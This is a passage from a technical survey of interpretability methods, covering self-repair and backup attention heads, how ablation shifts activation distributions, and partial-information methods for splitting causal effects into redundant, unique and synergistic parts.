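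McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would act as a kind of natural dropout and favour networks that can tolerate the loss. They did not test this.

There is better evidence that some self-repair is a by-product of mechanisms that are useful in the intact model. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream whether or not a head has been ablated. A component that suppresses a strong signal will also suppress less when that signal disappears.

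It is less clear why models have suppressors. Gupta and colleagues propose that they correct an overshoot. They measured the margin in favour of the correct name after each layer of the intact Pythia models, and found that it peaked partway through the four smaller models but at the final layer of the two largest. This fits the amount of suppression that can be released, which is about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Overshoot and suppression also broadly rose and fell together during training, but Gupta and colleagues didn't intervene on either during that process, so they treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

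Backup heads may need a different explanation. Rushing and Nanda discuss the "iterative inference" hypothesis, in which many layers refine a draft answer in the residual stream. Several heads could then be capable of copying a name. The earliest one would copy it and perhaps signal that it had been copied, so later heads would do less. If an experimenter removed the early head, that signal would be missing and a later head would copy the name instead.

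This hypothesis is speculative, but some evidence fits it. The backups also copy names in ordinary text, so they are active even when nothing has been removed. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if the task were already complete. However, they report, anecdotally, that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to be repaired. They suggest that some tasks may be too basic or too complex for several heads to share in this way.

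Models can also become robust to some other disturbances without being trained on them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers in the input. The models often still predicted the correct next number. Accuracy also stayed close to normal, on average across the layers they tested, when they removed up to all eight heads in one layer. Recovering from a corrupted sequence is a different problem from replacing a missing head, because the sequence still contains other numbers that reveal the pattern.

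## How ablation changes the distribution of activations

An information score averages over the combinations of component outputs that the intact model produces, while an ablation score averages over combinations that an experimenter creates. If two components share a lot of information, many of these created combinations never occur in the intact model. An ablation can then do damage because later layers respond badly to an unfamiliar state, even if another component holds a usable copy of the lost information.

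### Mutual information as distribution shift

On an input x, two heads in the same layer, A and B, output A(x) and B(x). Across inputs, these pairs follow a joint distribution p(a, b). Resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(x′), where x′ is a second input drawn independently. Head B still outputs B(x), because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs.

Head A's outputs still follow p(a) and head B's still follow p(b). But x and x′ are independent, so the pairs of outputs now follow p(a) p(b) instead of p(a, b).

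The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far a distribution p is from another distribution q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p / q)

With the intact distribution as p and the ablated one as q, this becomes

D = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ] = I(A; B)

which is the formula for mutual information. Resampling one of two heads therefore shifts their joint distribution by exactly the amount of information they share.

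For example, if A and B are copies of a fair bit, the intact model produces only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Resampling A makes all four combinations equally common, so half of the runs contain a combination that the intact model never produces. The mutual information and the divergence are both 1 bit.

For two Gaussian outputs with equal variance and correlation r, the divergence is ½ log₂(1 / (1 − r²)). The table also gives the reverse divergence, D(q ‖ p), which measures how implausible the ablated pairs would be as recordings of the intact model. The last column shows how much the standard deviation of A − B grows.

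| Correlation | I(A; B) in bits | Reverse divergence in bits | Growth in the spread of A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 4.95 | 3.2 times |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 68 | 10 times |

When two components share more information, ablating one of them puts the network in a more unusual state. Ablations are therefore hardest to interpret for the pairs that share the most information.

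This applies to information that A and B share with each other, which can differ from their redundancy about a target. For example, the two independent inputs to an OR gate have 0.311 bits of redundancy about its output but no mutual information, so resampling one of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

The derivation also works if B stands for all the other components in the layer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that one can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any intervention inside a network therefore creates a combination of activations that the model would almost never produce on its own. The information shared by one pair of heads accounts for only part of this shift in distribution.

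Drawing A's replacement only from inputs on which B had the same output preserves the joint distribution of A and B, but the replacement still contains the information that A shares with B. Researchers use approximations of this method when they remove input features, such as pixels. If A and B are perfect copies, the replacement always equals the original and the ablation has no effect. If they are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, the new value of A still has a correlation of 0.81 with the old one. Removing everything that A conveys about the input shifts the joint distribution because it makes A independent of B.

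### What each replacement value removes

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different input, or create a contradiction unlike anything that occurred in training.

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information disappeared, the best response would be to give each label a probability of ½. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label. Both interventions remove the correct information, but the second does far more damage.

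To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that least disturbs the model's predictions on average. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average damage can't be lower than the best constant's.

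| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output, including any constant part | A value that later layers may treat as a strong signal |
| Mean | Variation across the reference inputs | The average output, which may not resemble any real output |
| Resample | The link between the output and the current input | A realistic output that describes the wrong input |
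| Optimal | Variation across inputs | The constant that best suits the rest of the model |

Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling, and 11.1 percent as much as zero ablation. Since optimal ablation removes just as much information about the input as the other methods, they attribute the extra damage from those methods to spoofing.

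Zero ablation can also make unimportant components look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component may push later, relevant ones into unusual states. In its experiments on reducing a model to the parts needed for one task, zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation.

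Optimal ablation also introduces a bias when used to study redundancy. It replaces a component's activation with the value that lets the rest of the model perform best, and that value may help other components take over. Li and Janson acknowledge that it could activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Their argument is less convincing for indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small has backup name movers.

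Another option is to train the model with dropout, so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Zero ablation would then measure the effect of deleting a component more accurately. But Li and Janson note that training with dropout changes the model under study and encourages redundancy.

### Reversing the verdict on two gates

Whether two components count as causally redundant can depend on the choice of replacement. In the earlier OR and AND wirings, A and B both copy a fair input bit. The table shows how often the output still equals that bit after replacing A. The last two columns give the interaction effect Δ, with damage measured as lost accuracy. Replacing both A and B always lowers accuracy to 50 percent.

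| Replacement | Accuracy, OR | Accuracy, AND | Δ, OR | Δ, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | +½ | −½ |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | −½ | +½ |
| Resampled | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Best constant | 100% | 100% | +½ | +½ |

Replacing A with 1 instead of 0 reverses the result, because the OR gate then always outputs 1 and the AND gate outputs B. Resampling draws 0 and 1 equally often, so both gates reach 75 percent accuracy and neither shows an interaction. Optimal ablation uses 0 for the OR gate and 1 for the AND gate, so both look redundant.

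Mean ablation sets A to ½, a value it never normally takes. With the ReLU formulas given earlier, the OR gate then outputs ½ instead of 0 when the input is 0, and the AND gate outputs ½ instead of 1 when the input is 1. Whether the behaviour survives depends on how the next step processes ½.

All of these results correctly describe what the gates do, but they come from different tests. For example, one tests whether B can compensate when A is fixed at 0, and another tests whether there is at least one fixed value of A for which B can compensate. A claim that two components are causally redundant is therefore incomplete without the replacement value.

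Real neurons have the same problem, but nobody knows in advance which value means "off". Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement value on the λ scale described earlier, where 1 is a neuron's normal value and −1 is its value on the matching prompt with the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 5 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero gives λ = 4 on the true statement and λ = −4 on the false one. Zero ablation therefore pushes the signal far towards "true" in both cases instead of removing it.

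Mean ablation is neutral on average in a balanced dataset, but it can give individual pairs a large dose. If the dataset mean is 4 and the neuron's values on one pair are 4.4 and 4.6, setting the neuron to 4 gives λ = 5 on one prompt and −5 on the other. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response of later components levels off beyond λ = −1, so the straight-line law from the previous section holds only between −1 and 1. Two ablation studies of the same neuron can therefore report different amounts of compensation because their replacement values gave different doses.

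### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unusual state does not necessarily make a result misleading. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions create unusual states and when they matter.

They first proved that patching individual coordinates eventually produces activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, the value of one coordinate doesn't limit the others. Suppose instead that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

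Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence for three common methods in language models. The first adds the average difference between the activations for two classes of input. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which part of an activation vector encodes a chosen variable and swaps that part between inputs. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

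Divergence is harmless for many purposes if later layers don't respond to it. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, then adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 doesn't change the output, because W(h + v) = Wh. The same can happen in a non-linear layer. If the layer's output depends only on the sign of a number, replacing 5 with 1 leaves the output unchanged, even though it may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally.

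A shift in activations is harmful, or "pernicious" in Grant and colleagues' terms, if the intervention gives the expected answer by using a pathway that natural inputs don't activate. They construct a network with three neurons, which chooses class A if any of them is active. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or the second neuron, class-B inputs activate none, and no natural input activates the third. They then add the average difference between the classes to two class-B inputs. Both switch to class A, as expected, but for one of them the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third neuron, so the successful patch is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

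Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, natural inputs never produce a third class, C, when the context signal's strength is below 1. After the patch, a strength just above 0.75 is enough to produce C. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would conclude that the patch was safe.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls the altered activations towards averages of natural activations with the same values of the relevant variables. The penalty reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 in a synthetic task, and a small penalty also reduced it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, in both cases without lowering accuracy. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they had no general method for distinguishing the two.

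### Detecting the right answer from the wrong mechanism

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a benchmark for that problem by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each version of a model contained 24 extra units. A unit fired only if activity in a certain direction exceeded the highest value it reached on any benchmark prompt, so the units never affected the model's normal answers on those prompts.

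The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are", and between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions meant to switch the answer, then repeated each one with the planted pathways turned off. If a successful switch depended on the pathways, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

They planted four kinds of pathway. Three of them push individual neurons outside their natural ranges, either by adding normally silent neurons or by driving either one or 64 existing neurons. The fourth, called "in-range", spreads its signal over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of activations is unusual.

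The table shows how well different detectors separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the averages for each model, task and kind of pathway.

| Detector | Out-of-range pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
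| Clamping later neurons to natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting onto nearby natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Both distances describe the activation where the experimenter intervened. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between dimensions. On the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour distance was below chance for every model, so wrong-mechanism successes looked more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the real mechanism often needs a larger change.

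Tools that judge a patch by its distance from normal activity can be misleading. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. The library flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. But we would also expect a large effect from patching a component that matters, so this labelling could reject good evidence as well as miss bad evidence.

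The better detectors use the later layers instead. They rerun the model while clamping the later neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the logit margin disappears. High scores on the three out-of-range kinds of pathway are unsurprising, because those pathways produce the activity that clamping removes. The in-range results are more informative, and no detector was reliable on them. On the pronoun task, the best result for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.55.

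In-range pathways also most closely resemble the problem with resampling. When an experimenter resamples one of two similar heads, each head's output is ordinary, but the combination is new. If that combination doesn't push later neurons out of range, current detectors could easily miss its effect.

Liu and Chen also looked for wrong-mechanism successes in models without planted pathways. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied heavily on out-of-range activity. But when they barred DAS from using the most obvious directions, about 30 percent of its successes on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such activity.

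The low figure for standard interventions is encouraging but incomplete. In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes from the out-of-range kinds but at most 2.6 percent from the in-range kind. The evidence about ablation is also indirect, because the experiments tested patches that try to switch an answer rather than ablations that remove a component.

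### Separating compensation from general disturbance

Measurements on the intact model often disagree with ablation results, and the disagreement alone isn't enough to identify the cause. In two reward models, Nadaf compared each layer component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching it, and found rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways may compensate for the patched components, but patching could also produce such a mismatch by putting the model in unfamiliar states.

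Gong and colleagues ran controls that help separate these explanations. To find backup heads in GPT-2 small, they ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much each head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.941. If the growth reflected only general disturbance, removing other heads that disturb the model just as much should produce a similar ranking.

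To test this, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal reduced the logit margin and shifted the model's output. On two new sets of prompts, removing the matched heads gave average AUCs of 0.397 and 0.405, slightly below chance. Removing the name movers gave 0.944 and 0.934.

More severe damage didn't reproduce the ranking either. Removing a set of S-inhibition heads or a set of induction heads lowered the margin by about 1.3, compared with 0.28 for the name movers, but the AUCs were only 0.688 and 0.359. Removing unrelated heads along with the name movers also made the ranking worse, and the AUC fell to 0.74 with four extra heads.

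These controls are good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Some of that specificity comes from selection, though, because researchers identified the backups by removing the name movers. The controls match the sets of removed heads on their effect on the output, but the shift derived above depends on how much information the removed heads share with the others. Name movers and backups both attend to the correct name, so the name movers probably share more information with the backups than a random set of heads does. A stricter control would also match the sets on this shared information.

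In another control, Gong and colleagues removed the rescaling caused by layer normalisation by repeating the ablations with the divisors fixed at their values from the intact run. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept 81 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to clearly negative. Rescaling had therefore obscured some of the difference between the backups and other heads, and it accounted for roughly a fifth of the backups' apparent growth.

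The ranking did not depend much on the replacement value. The AUC was 0.941 with zero, 0.974 with the mean, 0.961 with an output from another prompt, and 0.963 with random Gaussian values. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC between 0.603 and 0.753. The partial removals described earlier also suggest that general disturbance is not the whole explanation, because the backups already mattered more when the name movers' output was reduced by only a quarter.

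### When behaviour in an unfamiliar state is enough

Even when ablation puts a model in an unusual state, its behaviour there is still a fact about the model, because its weights determine that behaviour just as they do for ordinary inputs. For some questions, knowing this behaviour is enough.

An engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting a head needs to know how the model performs without that head, because the ablated model is the one that will run. The same goes for testing whether a system tolerates the failure of a part. Liu and Chen make a similar point about control, arguing that an unnatural pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that changing some activations is sufficient to change the behaviour.

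Causal redundancy, as defined here, is also a claim about the altered model. If B preserves the behaviour after an experimenter sets A to a given value, B can compensate for that intervention, however unusual the resulting activations are.

A component that preserves a behaviour after an ablation may do so through a pathway that is inactive in normal use. Its success after the ablation therefore doesn't show what it contributes in the intact model.

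The reply is also not enough when an ablation fails to reveal compensation. If the behaviour collapses after A is removed, B may have lacked the necessary information, later layers may have been unable to use B's copy, or the replacement value may have given them false information about the input. Comparing several replacement values helps to separate these explanations. If the behaviour collapses under zero or resample ablation but survives optimal ablation, as with the AND gate, the remaining components still had enough information, and false information from the replacement value caused at least part of the damage.

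## Decomposing causal effects into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

The interaction effect is a single number for each pair of components, so opposite effects can cancel out. If two heads substitute for each other on half the prompts and depend on each other on the rest, their average interaction can be 0. Partial information decomposition (PID) avoids this problem for mutual information by measuring redundancy and synergy separately. Several recent methods try to split causal effects in the same way.

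### The largest effect of setting a component

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, starts from the largest change in the average output Y that someone can cause by setting a component A:

M(A) = max { E[Y | do(A = a)] − E[Y | do(A = a′)] }

The maximum runs over all pairs of values a and a′, while the other components keep their usual distribution. Jansma calls this the maximal average causal effect. M(A, B) is the same quantity when the experimenter sets both components. The split then follows minimum mutual information (MMI), with effects in place of information:

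redundant = min{ M(A), M(B) }

unique to A = M(A) − redundant

synergistic = M(A, B) − max{ M(A), M(B) }

In an OR gate whose inputs A and B are independent and each on with probability p, setting A to 1 makes the output 1. Setting A to 0 makes the output equal B, which averages p. M(A) is therefore 1 − p, and so is M(B). Setting both inputs can move the output from 0 to 1, so M(A, B) is 1. The redundant part is 1 − p, the synergistic part is p, and neither input has a unique part.

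When p is low, both inputs are usually off, and turning on either one usually changes the output. When p is high, both are usually on, and turning the output off generally requires setting both to 0. Jansma calls this synergistic because it takes a joint intervention, but it is also the typical sign of causal redundancy as defined here, since either input keeps the output on when the other is removed. The table compares Jansma's values with the interaction effect Δ, which equals p² when ablation sets an input to 0.

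| p | Jansma's redundancy | Jansma's synergy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The two measures move in opposite directions because Jansma's redundancy depends on whether either component alone is enough to change the output, while causal redundancy depends on whether either alone is enough to preserve it. Two components that back each other up very well can therefore be highly synergistic in Jansma's sense.

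Taking the minimum also shares MMI's main weakness of comparing only amounts. If the output is A + B, setting either bit changes it by 1 and setting both changes it by 2. The formulas then give 1 unit of redundancy and 1 of synergy, even though the effects just add up. Jansma acknowledges that critics have found MMI too simple, and notes that other definitions of redundancy would fit the same framework.

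How a causal effect splits into redundant, unique and synergistic parts depends on the state of the rest of the system. Jansma shows this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update according to their neighbours. In Rule 90, a cell's next state is always the XOR of its two neighbours. If the neighbours are random, setting one of them has no effect on average, so all the causal power is synergistic. If every cell is otherwise 0, setting either neighbour to 1 makes the cell 1, so the causal power is entirely redundant.

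Jansma's one test on a transformer used words instead of internal components. It measured how completing 25 phrases such as "this movie is" changed a sentiment model's positivity score. "Horribly bad" had a strongly redundant negative effect, "not bad" had a strong positive synergy, and the effect of "really bad" was mostly unique to "bad". These results match intuition but don't show how the method would perform on attention heads.

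### Whether observation is enough

Jansma's paper is partly a reply to *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024). Their method, SURD, splits the mutual information between past observations and a future one. They define causality as the information gained about the future, so the method doesn't require interventions.

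SURD avoids interventions because they can be costly, unethical or impossible. Nobody can rerun the stock market of 2008, for example. An intervention can also force a system out of its natural state, the problem the previous section described for ablation. SURD's results were consistent with the known structure of all 17 systems it was tested on. In one system, where two identical variables drove a third, none of the four competing methods fully identified the structure.

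Jansma objects that a measure of causality has to involve interventions and can't come from the joint distribution alone. Jansma also argues that SURD leaves out some kinds of redundancy. In another cellular automaton, a cell's next state is (A XOR B) OR C, so either C alone or A and B together can turn it on. PID has a term for redundancy between C and the pair (A, B), but SURD considers redundancy only between individual variables.

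In *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery*, Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025) are more explicit about what such an approach assumes. One of their assumptions is faithfulness, which says that statistical dependence and independence reflect the causal structure rather than coincidence. They call their extended method observational and say that its terms don't mean the same as PID's. They also defend having fewer terms than PID, which would have over 10²³ with nine variables, compared with 512 causal terms in their method.

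Faithfulness fails when two variables are perfect copies, as A and B are in the four wirings with identical recordings. Given A, the output is statistically independent of B, even in the wirings where it causally depends on both. SURD would assign 1 bit of redundancy to each of the four wirings.

Both sides have a reasonable case for the systems they have in mind. An observational method with stated assumptions may be the only option for a turbulent flow or a climate record. For a neural network, the objections to interventions on grounds of cost and ethics mostly don't apply, but the concern that interventions create unnatural states still does.

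### Gains across every combination of heads

Aghilar and colleagues start from ablation. Let L(C) be the model's loss when the heads in a set C run normally and the other heads under study are ablated. The gain from adding head i is

gain(i | C) = L(C) − L(C with i added)

They calculate this for every possible set C of the other heads, and write π for the gain when all the others are ablated. Each head then gets three scores:

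U = smallest gain

R = π − smallest gain

S = largest gain − π

The redundant (R), unique (U) and synergistic (S) scores add up to the largest gain. Suppose A and B are both on and ablation sets them to 0. In an OR gate, restoring A increases the output by 1 if B is ablated and by 0 if B is present, so R is 1 for A and the other scores are 0. In an AND gate, the gain is 0 if B is ablated and 1 if B is present, so S is 1. If the output is A + B, the gain is always 1, so U is 1. Unlike Jansma's formulas, these scores separate substitution, dependence and addition.

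Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed number per pair can't do this in general. Their example is the XOR of three random bits, where the first two bits don't help predict the output unless the third is known. Existing pairwise scores are either 0, which misses this three-way effect, or ±¼, which spreads it over the pairs. The new method gives each input a U of 0, an R of 0 and an S of ½.

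They also score pairs by measuring the interaction effect Δ in every context. The pair's R is the largest positive value of Δ, and its S is the size of the most negative value. Testing every context catches cases that ordinary pairwise ablation misses, such as the three-input OR gate. However, a pair's R and S can come from different contexts, and either or both might not resemble the intact model.

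### What the scores show for GPT-2 small

Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) under mean ablation, using the negative of the logit margin as the loss. The table shows some of the average scores for pairs of heads.

| Roles | Number of pairs | Mean S | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
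| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The paper's caption describes pairs with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but synergy exceeds redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. Elsewhere the paper correctly calls the S-inhibition pairs mildly synergistic. The third row is also inconsistent. The paper reports an S − R of 0.193 for the most synergistic pair, but the four pairs in that row average 0.380, and an average can't be higher than the maximum.

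The last row makes more sense because duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 both signal that a name has appeared before, so it is plausible that either can partly replace the other. However, the difference between R and S was much smaller in a larger analysis of 12 pairs with these roles, where mean R was 0.244 and mean S was 0.198.

Aghilar and colleagues also say that the method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs, but none of the ten heads is among the backups that Wang and colleagues documented. Head 9.6 has by far the highest redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues call it a backup, but it is one of the three main name movers.

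Head 9.6 has an R of 1.368, a π of 0.153 and a U of −1.214. If other heads merely made it unnecessary, its smallest gain would be 0 and its R would equal π. Instead, most of its R comes from contexts where it lowers the margin. A high R can therefore mean that a head becomes harmful rather than that another head can do its job.

The scores also depend heavily on π as the starting point. Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 have a π of −0.052 and −0.235, and Aghilar and colleagues present them as heads that patching barely detects. But they calculated π with the S-inhibition heads also ablated, and those heads normally steer name movers away from "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead restored 9.9's clean output, which already reflected that steering, and found the largest gain of any head.

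### The 26-head version

An appendix extends the analysis to 26 heads, six of which are labelled backups. If R measured the ability to take over, one might expect the backups to score highly.

| Heads | Range of R | Range of S |
|---|---|---|
| 6 labelled backups | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.76 |
| 4 labelled name movers | 0.05 to 0.76 | 0.64 to 2.56 |
| 2 negative name movers | 2.70 to 3.07 | 0.42 to 0.73 |

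The negative name movers have the highest R of the 26 heads. Head 10.7 raises the margin by 1.05 when the other 25 heads are ablated, but lowers it by 2.02 in its worst context. The formula counts this change from helping to hurting as redundancy.

The backups may still be able to compensate despite their low scores. A backup probably needs input from the S-inhibition heads to determine which name to copy, so it does little when every other head is ablated. It would contribute more if the S-inhibition heads were working and the name movers were ablated. Because that gain is larger than π, the formula counts it as synergy. This may be why backup 10.6 has an S of 0.654 and an R of only 0.031.

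The head labels also make the comparison harder. Head 10.10 is labelled a name mover here, although Wang and colleagues classed it as a backup. The list leaves out backup 10.2, which responded clearly when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers. The summary of role pairs has no row for backups, so it doesn't show whether backups substitute for name movers.

In this larger analysis, pairs with the same role are on average only slightly more redundant than synergistic. Mean R and S are 0.236 and 0.203 for name movers, and 0.158 and 0.148 for S-inhibition heads.

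These figures probably don't come from a complete search. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million combinations, which include all the contexts from the ten-head analysis. U is a minimum over contexts, so adding contexts can't raise it, yet the U of head 9.6 rose from −1.214 to −1.061. Incomplete sampling would explain the rise, as would different prompts. Aghilar and colleagues point out that incomplete coverage tends to make U too high.

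There is also direct evidence that the method has trouble with redundancy. In a test on synthetic data with eight inputs, including one pair designed to be redundant, its scores for unique inputs and synergistic pairs correlated with the true roles at 0.978 and 0.912. For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.185 for individual inputs and 0.261 for pairs.

The correlation may be low because the labels describe the data, while the scores describe the trained network. A network that receives two copies of an input could learn to add them, and both inputs would then have additive effects and an R of 0. If so, the low correlation reflects informational redundancy in the inputs without causal redundancy in the network.

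### Does redundancy vanish when inputs are independent?

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, keep mutual information but measure it under intervention. An experimenter sets every source independently, with all values equally likely, and calculates the effective information, which is how much information the sources then carry about the target. Yang and colleagues argue that independent sources have no redundancy, so the information each source carries on its own is unique and the rest is synergy.

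For an OR gate with independent inputs, this gives 0.311 bits of unique information to each input and 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits of synergy. MMI instead gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

The results differ because the proof doesn't use MMI. It names no particular redundancy measure and instead assumes that the measure has certain properties. Two of them matter most here:

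- The identity property sets the redundancy of A and B about the pair (A, B) equal to I(A; B), which is 0 if they are independent.
- The chain rule says that redundancy about two targets equals redundancy about one of them plus the average redundancy about the other once the first is known.

MMI has neither property. As an earlier section showed, it gives two independent bits 1 bit of redundancy about the pair.

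The proof considers the redundancy of A and B about A, B and the target T together, and applies the chain rule in two orders. Starting with the pair gives 0, because A and B are independent and T adds nothing once they are both known. Starting with T gives

0 = redundancy about T + redundancy about (A, B) once T is known

Yang and colleagues also assume that redundancy can't be negative, so both terms must be 0 and the redundancy about T vanishes.

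But the identity property also determines the last term, which has to equal I(A; B | T), the information that A and B share once T is known. If T is A XOR B, T and A together determine B, so this term is 1 bit. The redundancy about T would then have to be −1 bit, which contradicts the assumption that it can't be negative. For OR, the last term is 0.189 bits, so the redundancy would have to be −0.189 bits.

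No measure can therefore have all the properties the proof assumes, so the proof doesn't establish that redundancy vanishes for any actual measure. Allowing negative values wouldn't easily solve this problem. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that a measure that obeys the chain rule, and doesn't change when the target's values are relabelled, must violate one of two basic requirements. One is that a source with no information about the target shares no such information with other sources. The other is that two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

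Setting the sources independently removes source redundancy. But mechanistic redundancy can remain, as *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) also points out. For example, the OR gate has mechanistic redundancy under MMI.

The calculation is still useful. Under any PID measure, the 0.189 bits are synergy minus redundancy, which is a lower bound on synergy if redundancy can't be negative. Yang and colleagues correctly prove that this difference is never negative when the sources are independent, but the difference can't show that there is no redundancy.

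### Comparing the methods on the same wirings

The four wirings with identical recordings show how the methods differ. The first column of results uses SURD, the second uses Jansma's effects with p = ½, and the third uses effective information in bits. The last gives Aghilar and colleagues' scores for an input of 1 and a replacement value of 0. Parts not listed are 0.

| Output | Observed information | Largest average effect | Effective information | Gains across contexts |
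|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | R = 1 | U = 1 for A | U = 1 for A | U = 1 for A |
| A OR B | R = 1 | R = ½, S = ½ | U = 0.311 each, S = 0.189 | R = 1 each |
| A AND B | R = 1 | R = ½, S = ½ | U = 0.311 each, S = 0.189 | S = 1 each |
| Average of A and B | R = 1 | R = ½, S = ½ | U = 0.5 each, S = 0.5 | U = ½ each |

Only the last method distinguishes OR from AND. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns one gate into the other, so a method that treats both values equally can't distinguish them here. The gains method distinguishes them only because the experimenter chooses a replacement value. If the input were 0 and the replacement value were 1, the scores for OR and AND would swap, as Δ did earlier.

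The background therefore affects every interventional method. For Jansma, it is the distribution of the components that the experimenter doesn't set. For Aghilar and colleagues, it is the replacement value, which they set to each head's mean over 30 sentences with three unrelated names. Changing the background shifted their redundancy scores by 0.098 on average on synthetic data, but they don't report a similar test for the GPT-2 heads.

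Computing effective information requires a range of possible values for each variable. This is straightforward for bits, but a head's output consists of 64 continuous numbers with no obvious limits. Setting them independently and uniformly would mostly produce vectors that the head never outputs, which is an extreme case of the distribution shift that ablation causes.

The methods also differ in the data and computation they need. SURD needs only recordings. Effective information needs one term per component and one for the whole group, although the group term is hard to estimate for long vectors. Jansma's full decomposition has 4 parts for two components, 18 for three and 166 for four, and he puts the practical limit at around five components.

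Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head analysis took about 21 minutes on one processor. At the same speed, running every combination of 26 heads would take about 2.6 years, and all 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ combinations. Gong and colleagues' method of finding backups by removing the name movers first takes much less computation, and it keeps the S-inhibition heads in place.

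## Whether shared information predicts self-repair

Finding backups by ablation takes two runs per head, and the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. If informational redundancy predicted which heads compensate, researchers could use recordings of the intact model to shortlist them with much less computation.

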